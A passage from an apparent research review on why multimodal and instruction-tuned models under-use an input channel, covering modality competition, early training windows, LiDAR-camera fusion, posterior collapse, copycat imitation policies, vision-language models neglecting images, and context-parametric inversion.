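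Later results have weakened the finding. Even Wang and colleagues found an exception in a collection of sound events, where the joint network clearly beat both single-input ones. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, compared joint and single-input networks on four datasets, and the joint network lost only on a set of coloured digits designed to mislead. Gradient-Blending has a mixed record. In the same comparison, it raised accuracy from 59.5% to 63.8% on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions, but lowered it from 81.8% to 68.8% on videos of human actions. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, got 69.1% with it on CREMA-D and 70.8% by only adding a separate loss for each input, so giving each input its own loss seems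 to matter more than how the losses are weighted.

### The input that is fastest to learn

The gesture-recognition network of Wu and colleagues, which owed much of its accuracy to depth readings and almost none to colour images, had two branches that exchanged signals at several layers. Each branch made a prediction, and the network averaged the two. To find out how much the colour branch relied on depth, Wu and colleagues replaced the signal from the depth branch with its average over the training set, so that it no longer varied from clip to clip. The *conditional utilization rate* of depth given colour is the share of the colour branch's accuracy that disappears:

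u(depth | colour) = (accuracy with the depth signal − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the depth signal

The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy when it stopped receiving depth, so a branch that was right 80% of the time would drop to about 30%. The depth branch lost only 1% of its accuracy when it stopped receiving colour. The colour branch had mostly learned to pass on what the depth branch sent it.

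Wu and colleagues propose that a network trained on two kinds of input comes to rely on whichever it learns from faster. To test this, they trained dozens of networks per task with different random starts and learning rates, some of them on two identical copies of one input. Those networks relied more on one copy or the other about equally often, and the average difference in utilization between the copies was zero. With different inputs, the average difference was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for coloured digits and 0.1 for photographs of objects from the front and the back. This fits the theory that the favoured input depends on the data when the inputs differ and on chance when they are identical. On the object photographs, a penalty that drives weights towards zero, which engineers use to reduce overfitting, increased the imbalance.

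Utilization rates are only available after training, so Wu and colleagues looked for a substitute they could track during it. At each step they divide the squared length of the gradient on a group of weights by the squared length of the weights, which measures how strongly that step changes the group. They add this up over all steps so far, once for the layers that bring depth into the colour branch and once for the layers that process colour. The logarithm of the ratio of these two sums is the *conditional learning speed* of depth given colour. They do the same for colour given depth, and the difference between the two speeds closely tracks the difference in utilization.

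The balancing algorithm trains normally for one pass through the data and then tracks the difference. Whenever the difference exceeds a set tolerance, the algorithm takes five steps in which the lagging input's branch receives only an average signal from the other branch, so the lagging branch has to learn from its own input.

| Task | Best single input | Ordinary joint training | Balanced joint training |
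|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.1% | 45.3% | 91.0% |
| Objects, front and back views | 89.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Gestures, trained from scratch | 77.6% | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| Gestures, branches pretrained on Kinetics | 79.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% |

The gain on the digits is very large, but Wu and colleagues chose that task to make the problem visible. Every example contains a grey digit and a coloured copy. The colour nearly determines the digit in training but is a poor guide to it in the test. An ordinary joint network learns to rely on the colour and then fails the test, even though the grey image alone is enough for 99% accuracy. The gesture task had the most lopsided utilization, yet balancing added less than a point there, which is within the variation between repeated runs. It also reduced the average imbalance only from 0.4 to 0.3. So balancing can add very little even when the utilization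 rate is very low. When Huang, Wei and colleagues tried the algorithm on two other datasets, it added about one point on each.

### Whether an early disadvantage lasts

Kleinman and colleagues tested whether an input that falls behind early in training can catch up later. They cut small photographs into left and right halves, which were equally informative, so that only timing could make a difference. They fed each half into its own branch of the network and blurred the right half for the first part of training, then trained on sharp images for another 180 passes through the data. If the blur had lasted long enough, the units in the network's last layer still responded only to the left half. Accuracy also fell, but by less, because half a photograph is often enough to recognise what it shows. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

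In a second experiment, both halves were sharp, but during the early phase they came from different photographs, and the network had to name the contents of one of them, chosen at random. During this phase it could not learn anything that required combining the two halves. Afterwards, most units responded to one half or the other, and few responded to both. The effect did more harm in a transformer that had to recognise actions from two frames of a video, since detecting motion requires comparing the frames. Showing it mismatched frames at a sensitive stage of training lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%.

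Kleinman and colleagues conclude from this that training a model on text first and attaching a separately trained vision network later may leave it unable to represent information that text and images convey only together. They recommend training on all inputs from the outset. This would matter to anyone who adds channels to a finished language model, but it is an extrapolation, because none of their experiments added vision to a text model. Their results also include an exception. Early mismatches did almost no lasting harm to the video transformer when they trained it first to fill in missing patches of both frames and only afterwards to name the action.

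A 2025 study by Huang, Wei and colleagues supports the idea that timing matters. They tracked how each branch of a network learned on CREMA-D by measuring the average squared size of its gradients. Sound dominated a short early phase, which they call the "prime learning window". From video alone, the joint network recognised 35.1% of emotions after 50 passes through the data and 35.4% after 100. Their method, InfoReg, penalises the sound branch for changing its weights quickly during the early phase. This raised video-only accuracy to 49.7% and overall accuracy from 66.6% to 71.9%. Applying the same penalty only after the early phase gave an overall accuracy of 67.2%.

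The imbalance appears very early in training. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) describes a training run on CREMA-D with regular checks of each branch, starting at step 19 of 10,500. The sound branch was ahead from the second check to the last. But intervening as soon as possible isn't always best. *AIM* (2025) reports that its balancing method works less well if it starts late or if it starts at the very beginning, before the components it relies on are trained.

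When Huang, Wei and colleagues added a separate loss for each input throughout training, recognition from video alone reached 55.2%, higher than InfoReg achieved without such losses. This result casts some doubt on how firmly the learning window closes. The video branch lags in ordinary joint training partly because no loss there measures its performance alone.

The results of Tang and colleagues fit less well with the advice to train everything together. They first trained the sound and video branches separately on CREMA-D, then trained them jointly. With sound fixed at 5 passes of separate training, extending the video branch from 1 pass to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. They also estimated how much information appeared only when the two inputs were combined. With sound at 10 passes, this estimate rose from 0.27 to 0.30 as separate video training increased from 50 to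 100 passes, then fell to 0.28 at 200. The drop is in the direction Kleinman and colleagues would predict, but it is tiny, and the most accurate of the 25 combinations had 200 passes of video training and 5 of sound.

Whether training an input separately does harm depends on which input gets the head start. Extra time for the slow input balanced the two, but 20 training passes for sound and 50 for video left the video branch with no measurable information of its own when joint training began. A language model that receives a new channel looks more like the second case, because its stored knowledge has the head start.

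### Cameras and laser scanners in vehicles

Neglecting one input becomes a problem when the favoured input fails, as experiments on simulated vehicles show. In *SiMO*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied vehicles that share data from their cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances directly, to locate other vehicles around them. The team tested three existing designs that combine both sensors, with one sensor switched off. They scored each design by average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

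| System | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM2CP | 91.5% | 91.3% | 0% |
| BEVFusion | 94.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| UniBEV | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Separate single-sensor networks | – | 98.0% | 60.5% |
| SiMO | 97.9% | 97.1% | 69.6% |

The separate networks show that cameras alone can support a usable detector, but the joint systems detected nothing without LiDAR. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) warns that control systems can become brittle in the same way when one sensor dominates training.

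The camera branch may have learned something despite its score of zero. Wen, Zhao and colleagues argue that the later layers are tuned to a blend of features from both sensors and cannot use camera features alone. Ablation tests often have this problem, because removing an input also creates an input the network has never seen. The team's system trains each branch separately, converts the two sets of features to a common form, and then drops one sensor at random during further training. Both separate training and random dropping were needed, since camera-only detection stayed at zero when random dropping followed ordinary joint training and when separate training was used without random dropping.

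While the LiDAR worked, the cameras were nearly redundant even in SiMO, which scored no higher than the LiDAR-only network. Ignoring them did no harm until the LiDAR failed. Preparing for that failure can also lower the score when both sensors work. On recordings from real roads, SiMO scored 51.8% with both sensors after random dropping, compared with 69.4% for a network that used LiDAR alone, and its camera-only score was about 2%. The real data had only one camera view per vehicle, which makes distance hard to judge.

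### A sentence code that goes unread

Researchers working on text generation ran into a related problem in 2015. A *variational autoencoder* has an encoder that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, and a decoder that reconstructs the sentence from it. Its training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the words plus a KL term, which penalizes information in the code. The KL term measures how far the code's distribution for a given sentence departs from a fixed distribution used for all sentences.

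The decoder produces one word at a time and has access to the previous words, so it can predict fairly well without the code. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) describes how the decoder learns to ignore the code. Early in training, the code is noisy and not much help, and the easiest way to lower the loss is to make the code the same for every sentence, which brings the KL term to zero. Once the decoder ignores the code, hardly any gradient reaches the encoder, so the code stays uninformative. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*.

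One remedy in the 2015 paper is to start with no penalty for using the code and raise it gradually, so that the decoder learns to use the code before the penalty grows. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) reviews other remedies, including word dropout, which blanks out a share of the preceding words (40% in one case) so that the decoder gets less information from them and the code becomes more useful. The review favours combining the gradual penalty with a threshold below which the penalty, known as the KL term, no longer counts.

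A language model with a new channel is similar in that a strong predictor of text already has most of what it needs without the channel. It differs in that no penalty like the KL term applies when the model reads a tool's output. It is unclear how much this difference matters. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) notes that the mathematics of posterior collapse is not well understood, and that collapse may occur even without the approximation that introduces the KL term.

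### Policies that repeat their last action

The other parallel comes from *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to control a robot or a car by predicting what an expert did. Several groups found that giving the network previous camera frames as well as the current one made its driving worse, even though a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, explain why with the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green and then accelerates in every frame. A network can be right in all frames but one by working out the previous action from the last two frames and repeating it. It would score 99% on a 100-frame recording, but in a real car it would keep braking after the light turned green.

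They looked for this "copycat problem" in six simulated robot tasks, training a network to imitate an expert from the current observation and the one before. They then trained a second network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. For a simulated humanoid, the squared error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.69 for the expert. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward, and some that controlled a simulated cheetah never started to move.

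The usual test on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the network predicts the expert's actions better with the longer history there too. This means the fault isn't overfitting. The network fails only when it acts for itself and its own past actions replace the expert's. An earlier paper by de Haan and colleagues had named the broader problem *causal confusion*, but its experiments inserted the previous action into the input by hand. Wen, Lin and colleagues showed that a network will recover the previous action from raw observations without being given it. They improved performance by training the network to discard information about the previous action that did not also help predict the next one.

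An agent trained on transcripts of successful work is in a similar position. Its last action is a good guide to its next one, and warnings that call for a change of course are as rare as the light turning green. If such warnings appear in 1% of the training steps, ignoring them raises the training loss very little.

### Small networks, separate branches, training from scratch

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with language models. Many of the recent results come from an 18-layer image network and a few thousand clips of actors, and a method that works there may only suit that dataset. A larger network could neglect an input less, because it has room for every input, or more, because it can fit its training data more completely from the favoured one.

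Most of the designs also give each input its own branch, which a written warning to a language model does not have. When Wang and colleagues combined pictures and sound in the middle of the network instead of at the end, the joint network no longer did worse than one trained on pictures alone, but it was only 0.2 points better. The copycat result is more worrying for text channels, because that network processed old and current observations together in all its layers and still under-used the current one.

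Nearly all the networks started from random weights, and the early window is a property of training from that start. None of these experiments shows whether fine-tuning a trained model opens a new window or begins after the old one has closed. The patch-filling transformer of Kleinman and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Language models are also first trained to predict missing parts of their input, which is closer to filling in patches than to naming an action. That training may leave them better able to learn from a new kind of input than Kleinman and colleagues' classifiers were.

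## Experiments on images and audio added to a trained language model

Engineers usually build language models that read images by attaching a vision network to a finished language model, though Kleinman and colleagues advise against training on text first and adding vision later. An *encoder*, a separate network trained on images, divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A *projection*, usually a very small network, converts each list into a vector like those that represent words inside the language model. These vectors, called *image tokens*, join the tokens of the question in one sequence. Sound enters the same way, through an encoder trained on audio.

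Fine-tuning on images paired with text then teaches the system to use the new tokens. This updates only the projection in some designs and also the language model in others. The loss is still cross-entropy on text, such as a caption or an answer, so a detail of the image can lower it only if it helps predict the text.

Adding images or audio to a trained language model is the closest tested parallel to giving a trained agent a new tool or monitor. The language model has its parametric knowledge before it receives any images, so in the linear theory's terms it has already learned input A. But a tool's output or a written warning consists of words, which the model can already read. To measure how much this difference matters, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, told six small open models to answer only from evidence that contradicted common knowledge, for example that the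 Eiffel Tower stands in a desert. The models preferred the answer that fitted the evidence 73.9% of the time when the evidence was a sentence and 45.7% of the time when it was an image. The comparison favours text, because the sentence states the fact outright. Still, it suggests that experiments on images overstate how much a model would neglect a text channel.

### Answers with part of the image missing

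In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of questions about whether a given object appears in an image. They deleted some of the image tokens at random before passing the rest to the language model. With 75% of the tokens missing, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing than with none missing. But without the image, all seven models they tested dropped to near chance, so they were clearly using it.

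The drop may be small only because image tokens carry overlapping information. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so a quarter of the tokens may still describe most of the picture. Lan and colleagues therefore altered the images themselves, using questions whose correct answer was yes. Blacking out the object's pixels lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of yes answers from 99% to 94%, though a black silhouette still shows an object's shape. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered the rate to 84%. Molmo-7B's rate fell further, from 94% to 67% and 46% respectively.

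Lan and colleagues also had an image generator replace the object with something unrelated, which made "no" the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. To find the source of these errors, they subtracted the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". The difference was near zero without an image but remained clearly higher after the swap. So the wrong answers came partly from the image, presumably from the surroundings, as when a baseball field suggests a baseball glove. The models relied on the rest of the scene and gave too little weight to the relevant detail.

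Most of the models also failed to treat a missing image as a reason for doubt. When Lan and colleagues removed the image and offered "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models almost never chose it. But two of those six chose "unknown" about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images with their original questions from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write harder questions about the same images. For the hardest set, Gemini received only the image and an instruction not to hint at what the image showed. All eleven models they tested did worse on these questions than on the originals. A selection of the results follows.

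| Model | Weights | Original question | Question written from the image alone | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 74.3% | 35.9% | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 64.6% | 31.6% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | proprietary | 61.1% | 33.3% | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 64.8% | 38.4% | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 69.3% | 42.0% | 27.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | open | 50.2% | 15.9% | 34.3 |
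| Llama-3.2 11B | open | 39.8% | 15.2% | 24.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | open | 49.8% | 10.0% | 39.8 |

Singla and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models rely on the wording of a question, but their own ablation test gives a reason to doubt this. Without the image, the six smaller open models answered 5% to 9% of the original questions correctly, compared with 40% to 69% with it. They could therefore gain little by guessing from the question alone, unlike the question-only networks that did well on older datasets. The drops may instead occur because the new questions are harder. A language model rated the difficulty of the hardest set at 4.07 out of 5, compared with about 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini had supplied for that set.

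The study also concludes that open models lose more accuracy than proprietary ones, but the difference seems to depend on the particular model rather than on whether it is open or proprietary. The two open Qwen3.5 models kept about 60% of their original accuracy, more than the four proprietary models, which kept between 46% and 55%. The smaller Qwen3.5 model also had the highest score of all on the hardest questions. The other five open models kept between 20% and 38%.

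For two of the easier sets, Gemini had built each question from simpler ones about parts of the image. When Singla and colleagues added these simpler questions and their answers to the prompt as examples, average accuracy rose by about 18 points. The examples seem to concern the same image as the question, which would give the model some of the visual facts as text. The gain may come from reading those facts rather than from using the image better.

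How much a model depends on an image also varies with the kind of question. *What Do Chart Question Answering Benchmarks Measure?* reports that removing the chart hurts performance most on questions that require looking up a value in it.

### When the image contradicts what the model knows

Li and colleagues tested the six models on WhatIfVis, their set of 3,049 examples that contradict common knowledge about colour, size, number, weight, or place and time. Each question comes with an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore it. A model scores on an example only if it prefers the right answer under both instructions. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always followed the image or always followed common knowledge would score zero. The models averaged 14.7% when the contradicting information was given as images and 43.4% when it was given as sentences.

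Almost all of this difference appeared when the models were told to follow the evidence. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time whether the evidence was an image or a sentence. The gap between images and sentences was also wider for the larger model in each of the three families tested. In Qwen3.5, it was 18.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 55.8 points for the 9-billion-parameter model.

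The models made errors in both directions, favouring their own knowledge on number, weight, and place and time, but the image on colour and size. In one example, a model was given an image of a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore it, but still answered that a watermelon's rind is red. Models can sometimes distinguish the two sources. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses images of 469 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and analyses only those for which the model correctly gives both the colour in the image and the usual one.

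Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tested a milder conflict by asking models to fill in a missing word in a photograph's caption. In their example, a caption about women playing something on a beach suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. They call a case biased if the model chooses a wrong word when given only the text and keeps it after receiving the photograph.

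The models also answered simple questions about each photograph. In biased cases, Gemma 3 4B recognised the right activity 93% of the time, but rejected the false alternative (that the women were playing volleyball) only 16% of the time. When the photograph corrected its first guess, the figures were 99% and 60%. Across four models, the two groups differed by an average of about 10 points in recognising the right activity and 34 points in rejecting the wrong one. The right answer was always "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a tendency to say yes may explain some of the low scores, but it less easily explains the difference between the two groups.

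If a model answered all the questions about a photograph correctly, it usually completed the caption correctly too, even when the text alone made the wrong word at least 99 times as probable as the right one. In those cases the five models were right 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% when the text favoured the wrong word less strongly. A strong expectation from the text therefore seldom overrode facts the model had fully worked out. Fang and colleagues add that this kind of bias is harder to find in stronger models.

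Models can neglect sound in favor of images in the same way. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MMA-Bench from 658 short videos with a visible sound source. They made a second version of each video with the wrong sound, such as a dog barking over footage of a church bell, and asked models to identify the visible object and the sound. On the mismatched videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT identified the object about as accurately as before, but their accuracy on the sound fell to between 1% and 4%. Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 lost some accuracy on both questions.

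Ordinary videos would hardly have revealed this, because their sound is partly redundant and a model can score well without using it. When Chen and colleagues silenced the matched videos, Gemini still named the missing sound correctly 59.2% of the time, evidently by inferring it from the picture. In *EmoMM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe a case where models that judge people's emotions neglect the video instead.

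Text had more influence than either sound or pictures. Chen and colleagues added a false caption to the prompt, such as "Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle in it. All four models became much less accurate, and the false caption reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni and PandaGPT more than mismatched sound had. A written warning would probably have the same influence, so models would be less likely to ignore it but more likely to trust it too much.

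### Facts that survive to the last layer

When a model's answer contradicts an image, the encoder may have lost the relevant fact. Li and colleagues tested this with pictures of animals that had the wrong number of legs. Three models answered almost no questions about these pictures correctly. The team then trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the models' last-layer image tokens. They trained it only on ordinary photographs so that it could not learn to draw extra legs. Two people counted the legs in the reconstructions, and the count matched the altered picture in 93% to 98% of cases, although the reconstructions blurred fine textures.

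So the number of legs was present in the image tokens throughout the network and was, in principle, available to later tokens. But the image generator and the network connecting it to the model were trained extensively for this one job, and the language model may be unable to extract the same information. The result also covers only coarse features. Li and colleagues accept earlier evidence that image encoders discard small objects and precise textures.

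Simpler readouts show the same pattern for speech. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of five models with seven or eight billion parameters. One of them, Ultravox, connects a speech encoder to the language model Llama 3.1. A probe on Ultravox's last layer identified the speaker from among 40 people with 55.6% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance.

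Billa also found that Ultravox encoded which emotion an actor was expressing but did not use that information when asked to identify the emotion. A probe on the model's last layer picked the correct emotion out of six 55.7% of the time. When Ultravox itself had to choose among the six, it was right 17.3% of the time, barely more than the 16.7% expected from guessing.

### A scoring rule learned from text

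Billa's explanation centres on the model's *scoring rule*, the function that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word. Training mostly on text produced this function, so it responds usefully to the directions in which text varies. If emotion varies along other directions, the model has never learned what to do with them. Billa defines the gap between the information present and the information the model can use as

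I(Z; A) − GMI(A)

Z stands for the vectors the language model receives, and A for an attribute such as emotion. The first term is their mutual information, the most that an ideal reader could recover about A from Z. The second is the *generalized mutual information*, the most that the model's fixed scoring rule can extract. This second measure comes from communication theory, where it describes a receiver designed for a different signal from the one that arrives.

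Billa proves a bound on how much usable information can be lost because of the mismatch. The bound grows with the product of two quantities: the distance between the new vectors and the vectors that text produces, and how sharply the model's log-probabilities change when its input changes.

Billa tested whether models use the unfamiliar directions by removing those that text hardly uses. In a model whose image encoder, DINOv2, had no training on captions, these directions contained 71% of the variation in the image tokens. Removing them lowered the cross-entropy by 11.1%, so they had been making the model's predictions worse. In Ultravox, removing 64% of the variation lowered the cross-entropy by 1.4%. The effect must depend on the text the model has to predict, though, because a model that only transcribes speech doesn't need the speaker's tone.

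When SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, replaced DINOv2 in an otherwise identical model, the unfamiliar directions contained only 25% of the variation, and removing them changed the loss by 0.5%. Billa argues that SigLIP fits the language model better partly because it discards what captions leave out. If so, information such as texture is lost before the language model can learn to use it.

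The strongest evidence comes from a small fine-tune. Billa trained Ultravox to name the emotion in recordings from CREMA-D by adding small trainable matrices to the language model, leaving the speech encoder and the projection unchanged. In the latest version of the paper, whose figures differ from those in earlier versions, the model's accuracy on 1,002 held-out recordings rose from 17.3% to 61.8%, while the emotion probe's accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 63.2%. The fine-tune therefore mainly taught the model to use information it already had, though some of the gain may come from learning the format of the task. The probe for speaker identity did not improve, so training on emotion had not made the model better at representing voices in general.

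The theory behind this result is less well supported. The two models that differ only in their image encoder contradict Billa's claim that the bound correctly ranks the models by how much information they lose. The product in the bound is 53.7 with SigLIP and 20.2 with DINOv2, although the SigLIP model loses less. The effects are also much smaller for images than for speech. Between the projection and the last layer, the probe's accuracy on speaker identity fell by up to 39%, whereas its accuracy on kinds of object changed by about 2% at most.

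By this account, a model would need training that rewards it for using a signal in an unfamiliar form, such as a raw vector of risk scores. It could use a plain-English warning without such training, but it might still ignore the warning.

### Examples that require the new channel

Chen and colleagues point out that most training data for these models are built on the assumption that picture, sound and text agree, so the inputs are often redundant.

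Li and colleagues fine-tuned their six models on data without this weakness. Each training image contradicted common knowledge and appeared with both instructions, so the right answer was sometimes in the image and sometimes in the model's memory. A model that relied on only one source would be wrong half the time, as with the paired photographs of Goyal and colleagues. The average score on WhatIfVis rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. The training images covered only place and time, yet scores on colour rose to nearly 80%. Scores on weight barely improved, perhaps because a model has to infer weight from other things in the picture.

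Li and colleagues also raised the original models' average score with a much smaller change, which required no fine-tuning and no instruction in the prompt. They searched for a single direction in the models' activations that controls whether the models follow the image or their own knowledge, then set the value along that direction. This raised the score to 37.7%, while using a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. The models evidently had much of the ability to use either source but did not reliably select the right one.

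Other kinds of training on examples that require the added channel also helped. Chen and colleagues report better use of sound and pictures after fine-tuning on a mixture of matched and mismatched videos. Singla and colleagues improved a small model with reinforcement learning on their image questions, without changing its image encoder. None of these studies varied only the share of examples that require the channel, so it is unclear how large that share must be.

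### What the model has already written

A model that uses an image at the start of its answer may stop using it later. How long it needs the image depends partly on the length of the answer. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all image tokens after a chosen layer. One-token answers to multiple-choice questions stayed fairly accurate after early removal, but captions became much worse unless the tokens remained until the late layers. Substituting image tokens from earlier layers left the captions almost the same in meaning, which suggests that the later layers hardly changed the tokens. The model still needed to read the image at those layers, even though it had finished processing it.

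In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's need to attend to the image changes as it writes an answer. They blocked attention to the image tokens from a chosen point in the answer onwards, but kept everything the model had already computed. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B. If the model could read the image while processing the question, blocking access afterwards did not reduce the accuracy of short, direct answers. When it reasoned step by step about how many objects of a given colour a picture contained, blocking access from the first token lowered its accuracy. Blocking access after 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two thirds as much, and blocking it after 64 tokens had very little effect.

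Osaka and colleagues show that the model's use of the image depends more on what the text says than on how long it is. When the prompt included a description giving every object's colour, the model no longer needed the image while answering. Neither a description without the colours nor unrelated text of the same length had this effect. The model's own writing made a similar difference. Blocking the image before the model had written down the relevant colours reduced its accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no measurable effect.

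In a further test, Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored image information with that of another picture with a different correct count. The swap shifted the model's answers towards the new count if it was made before the model had written down the colours, but not if it was made afterwards. This does not prove that writing the colours down caused the difference, because the model might already have settled on an answer by then. They ran this test on only one model, using artificial scenes.

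The model also retains information from earlier access to the image that does not appear in the text. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same 64-token opening under two conditions and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the model had been able to read the image while processing the question, and from 80% to 66% when it had not.

Agents may treat tool outputs similarly. Once an agent has copied a result into its reasoning, it may rely on the copy and stop consulting the original. If it copied a number wrongly, it could keep using the wrong number even though the right one is still in its input.

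## Experiments on fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt

A language model can already read text in its prompt, without an added encoder or projection. If fine-tuning teaches the model to neglect that text, the cause is probably the training examples rather than an unfamiliar form of input. Most of the evidence comes from *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns from thousands of requests paired with good responses. Many requests include a document, table or list to work from, so this training ought to make models better at using supplied text. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that it does at first, but that further training undoes much of the gain.

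### Reliance that rises and then falls

The researchers fine-tuned three open models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca), and reported results for six model-dataset pairings. Every 50 training steps, they ran conflict tests, in which the prompt contradicted something the model had learned earlier. One test used biographies of 500 real people with the names changed, so that one said Enrico Fermi painted the Mona Lisa. Another had 400 questions about invented events, such as an earthquake in 2030 after which Afghanistan moves its capital from Kabul to Herat. The third asked the model to give a famous saying the wrong ending, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". A response counted as following the prompt if it contained the answer the prompt called for.

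Llama 2 7B followed the prompt in about 30% of cases before fine-tuning, about 60% at the peak, and about 35% later in training. On the invented events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before it started to decline. The average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising long after the decline began. One of these was SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer, so even a benchmark meant to test the use of supplied text did not reveal the decline. The other pairings showed the same rise and fall. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent the decline.

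A model that rejects the claim that Fermi painted the Mona Lisa isn't obviously a worse model. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares models before and after instruction tuning, treats rejecting a short, unsupported falsehood as the right response. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the sayings, where the request is clear and nobody asserts anything false, or to the runs in which the prompt told the model to use only the supplied text. At least part of the fall is therefore due to models under-using what is in the prompt.

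### Examples the model could answer anyway

Reliance on the prompt often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, while the benchmark scores were still improving, so overfitting doesn't explain the fall. The instruction data might also have caused it by teaching the model facts that contradicted the tests. About 5% of Alpaca mentions countries or their capitals. Goyal, Baek and colleagues removed those examples and then tested the model with false claims about capitals, but reliance on the prompt still rose and then fell.

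A shortage of examples with supplied text also does not seem to explain the fall. Only about 30% of Alpaca has such text, but training on that part alone still produced the fall, as did training only on SQuAD.

The examples that do have supplied text still differ in how much the model needs it. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the prompt includes an overview of his career, a model that already knows the answer can ignore the overview. If the task is to rank players by a table of scores, the model has to read the table, so this is a *context-critical example*. Text can also become redundant partway through a response, because in this kind of training the model predicts each word from the correct words before it. If the task is to list the top scorers of a given country, the model can infer the country from the first name and may be able to supply the others from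 memory.

To test whether redundant examples cause the fall in reliance on the prompt, Goyal, Baek and colleagues measured the model's loss on each response with the supplied text removed. The text can reduce the loss by at most that amount, so it can't help much when the loss is already low. They dropped the 25% of examples with the lowest losses and trained on the rest. With Alpaca, reliance barely fell from its peak, and with SQuAD it did not fall at all. The smaller amount of data can't be the reason, because keeping only the Alpaca examples with supplied text had removed far more data without stopping the fall. However, the filtering lowered benchmark scores compared with training on all of Alpaca.

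### Two pulls on one attention weight

Goyal, Baek and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a transformer that has one layer and one attention head. Its input is three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The correct answer is always the context token. The model scores the possible answers by

score = σ_c · v(c) + σ_s · v(s) + σ_r · v(r)

Each σ is the model's attention to a token, and each v lists how strongly that token supports each possible answer. In a context-critical example, v(s) supports every answer equally. In a redundant example, the model has memorised the fact, so v(s) supports the right answer more strongly than v(c) does. In the main result, training changes only the σ values.

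A simplified case with invented numbers shows how redundant and context-critical examples compete. It has 100 possible answers, equal numbers of each kind of example, and no relation token. The context adds 4 to the right answer's score. The subject adds 9 in redundant examples and nothing in context-critical ones. An example's pull on attention is the probability the model still gives to wrong answers, multiplied by the difference between the scores added by the context and the subject. That difference is 4 for context-critical examples and 5 for redundant ones.

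| Share of attention on the context | Probability of right answer, context-critical | Probability of right answer, redundant | Pull towards the context | Pull towards the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 87% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 41% | 2.8 | 2.9 |

At first, nearly all the error comes from the context-critical examples, so they determine the direction of training. As attention moves to the context, the model does better on these examples but makes less use of the memorised facts that made the redundant examples easy. The two groups have equal and opposite effects on training when the context receives about 93% of the attention, and beyond that point the redundant examples have the larger effect.

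For their full model, Goyal, Baek and colleagues prove that the first training step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back. If the context then contradicts a memorised fact, the model favours the context's answer more after the first step than before it or after the second. They also prove that adding recall examples, which have no context, strengthens the pull of attention towards the subject. When v can also change, the model begins to memorise the answers to context-critical examples, which makes those examples redundant.

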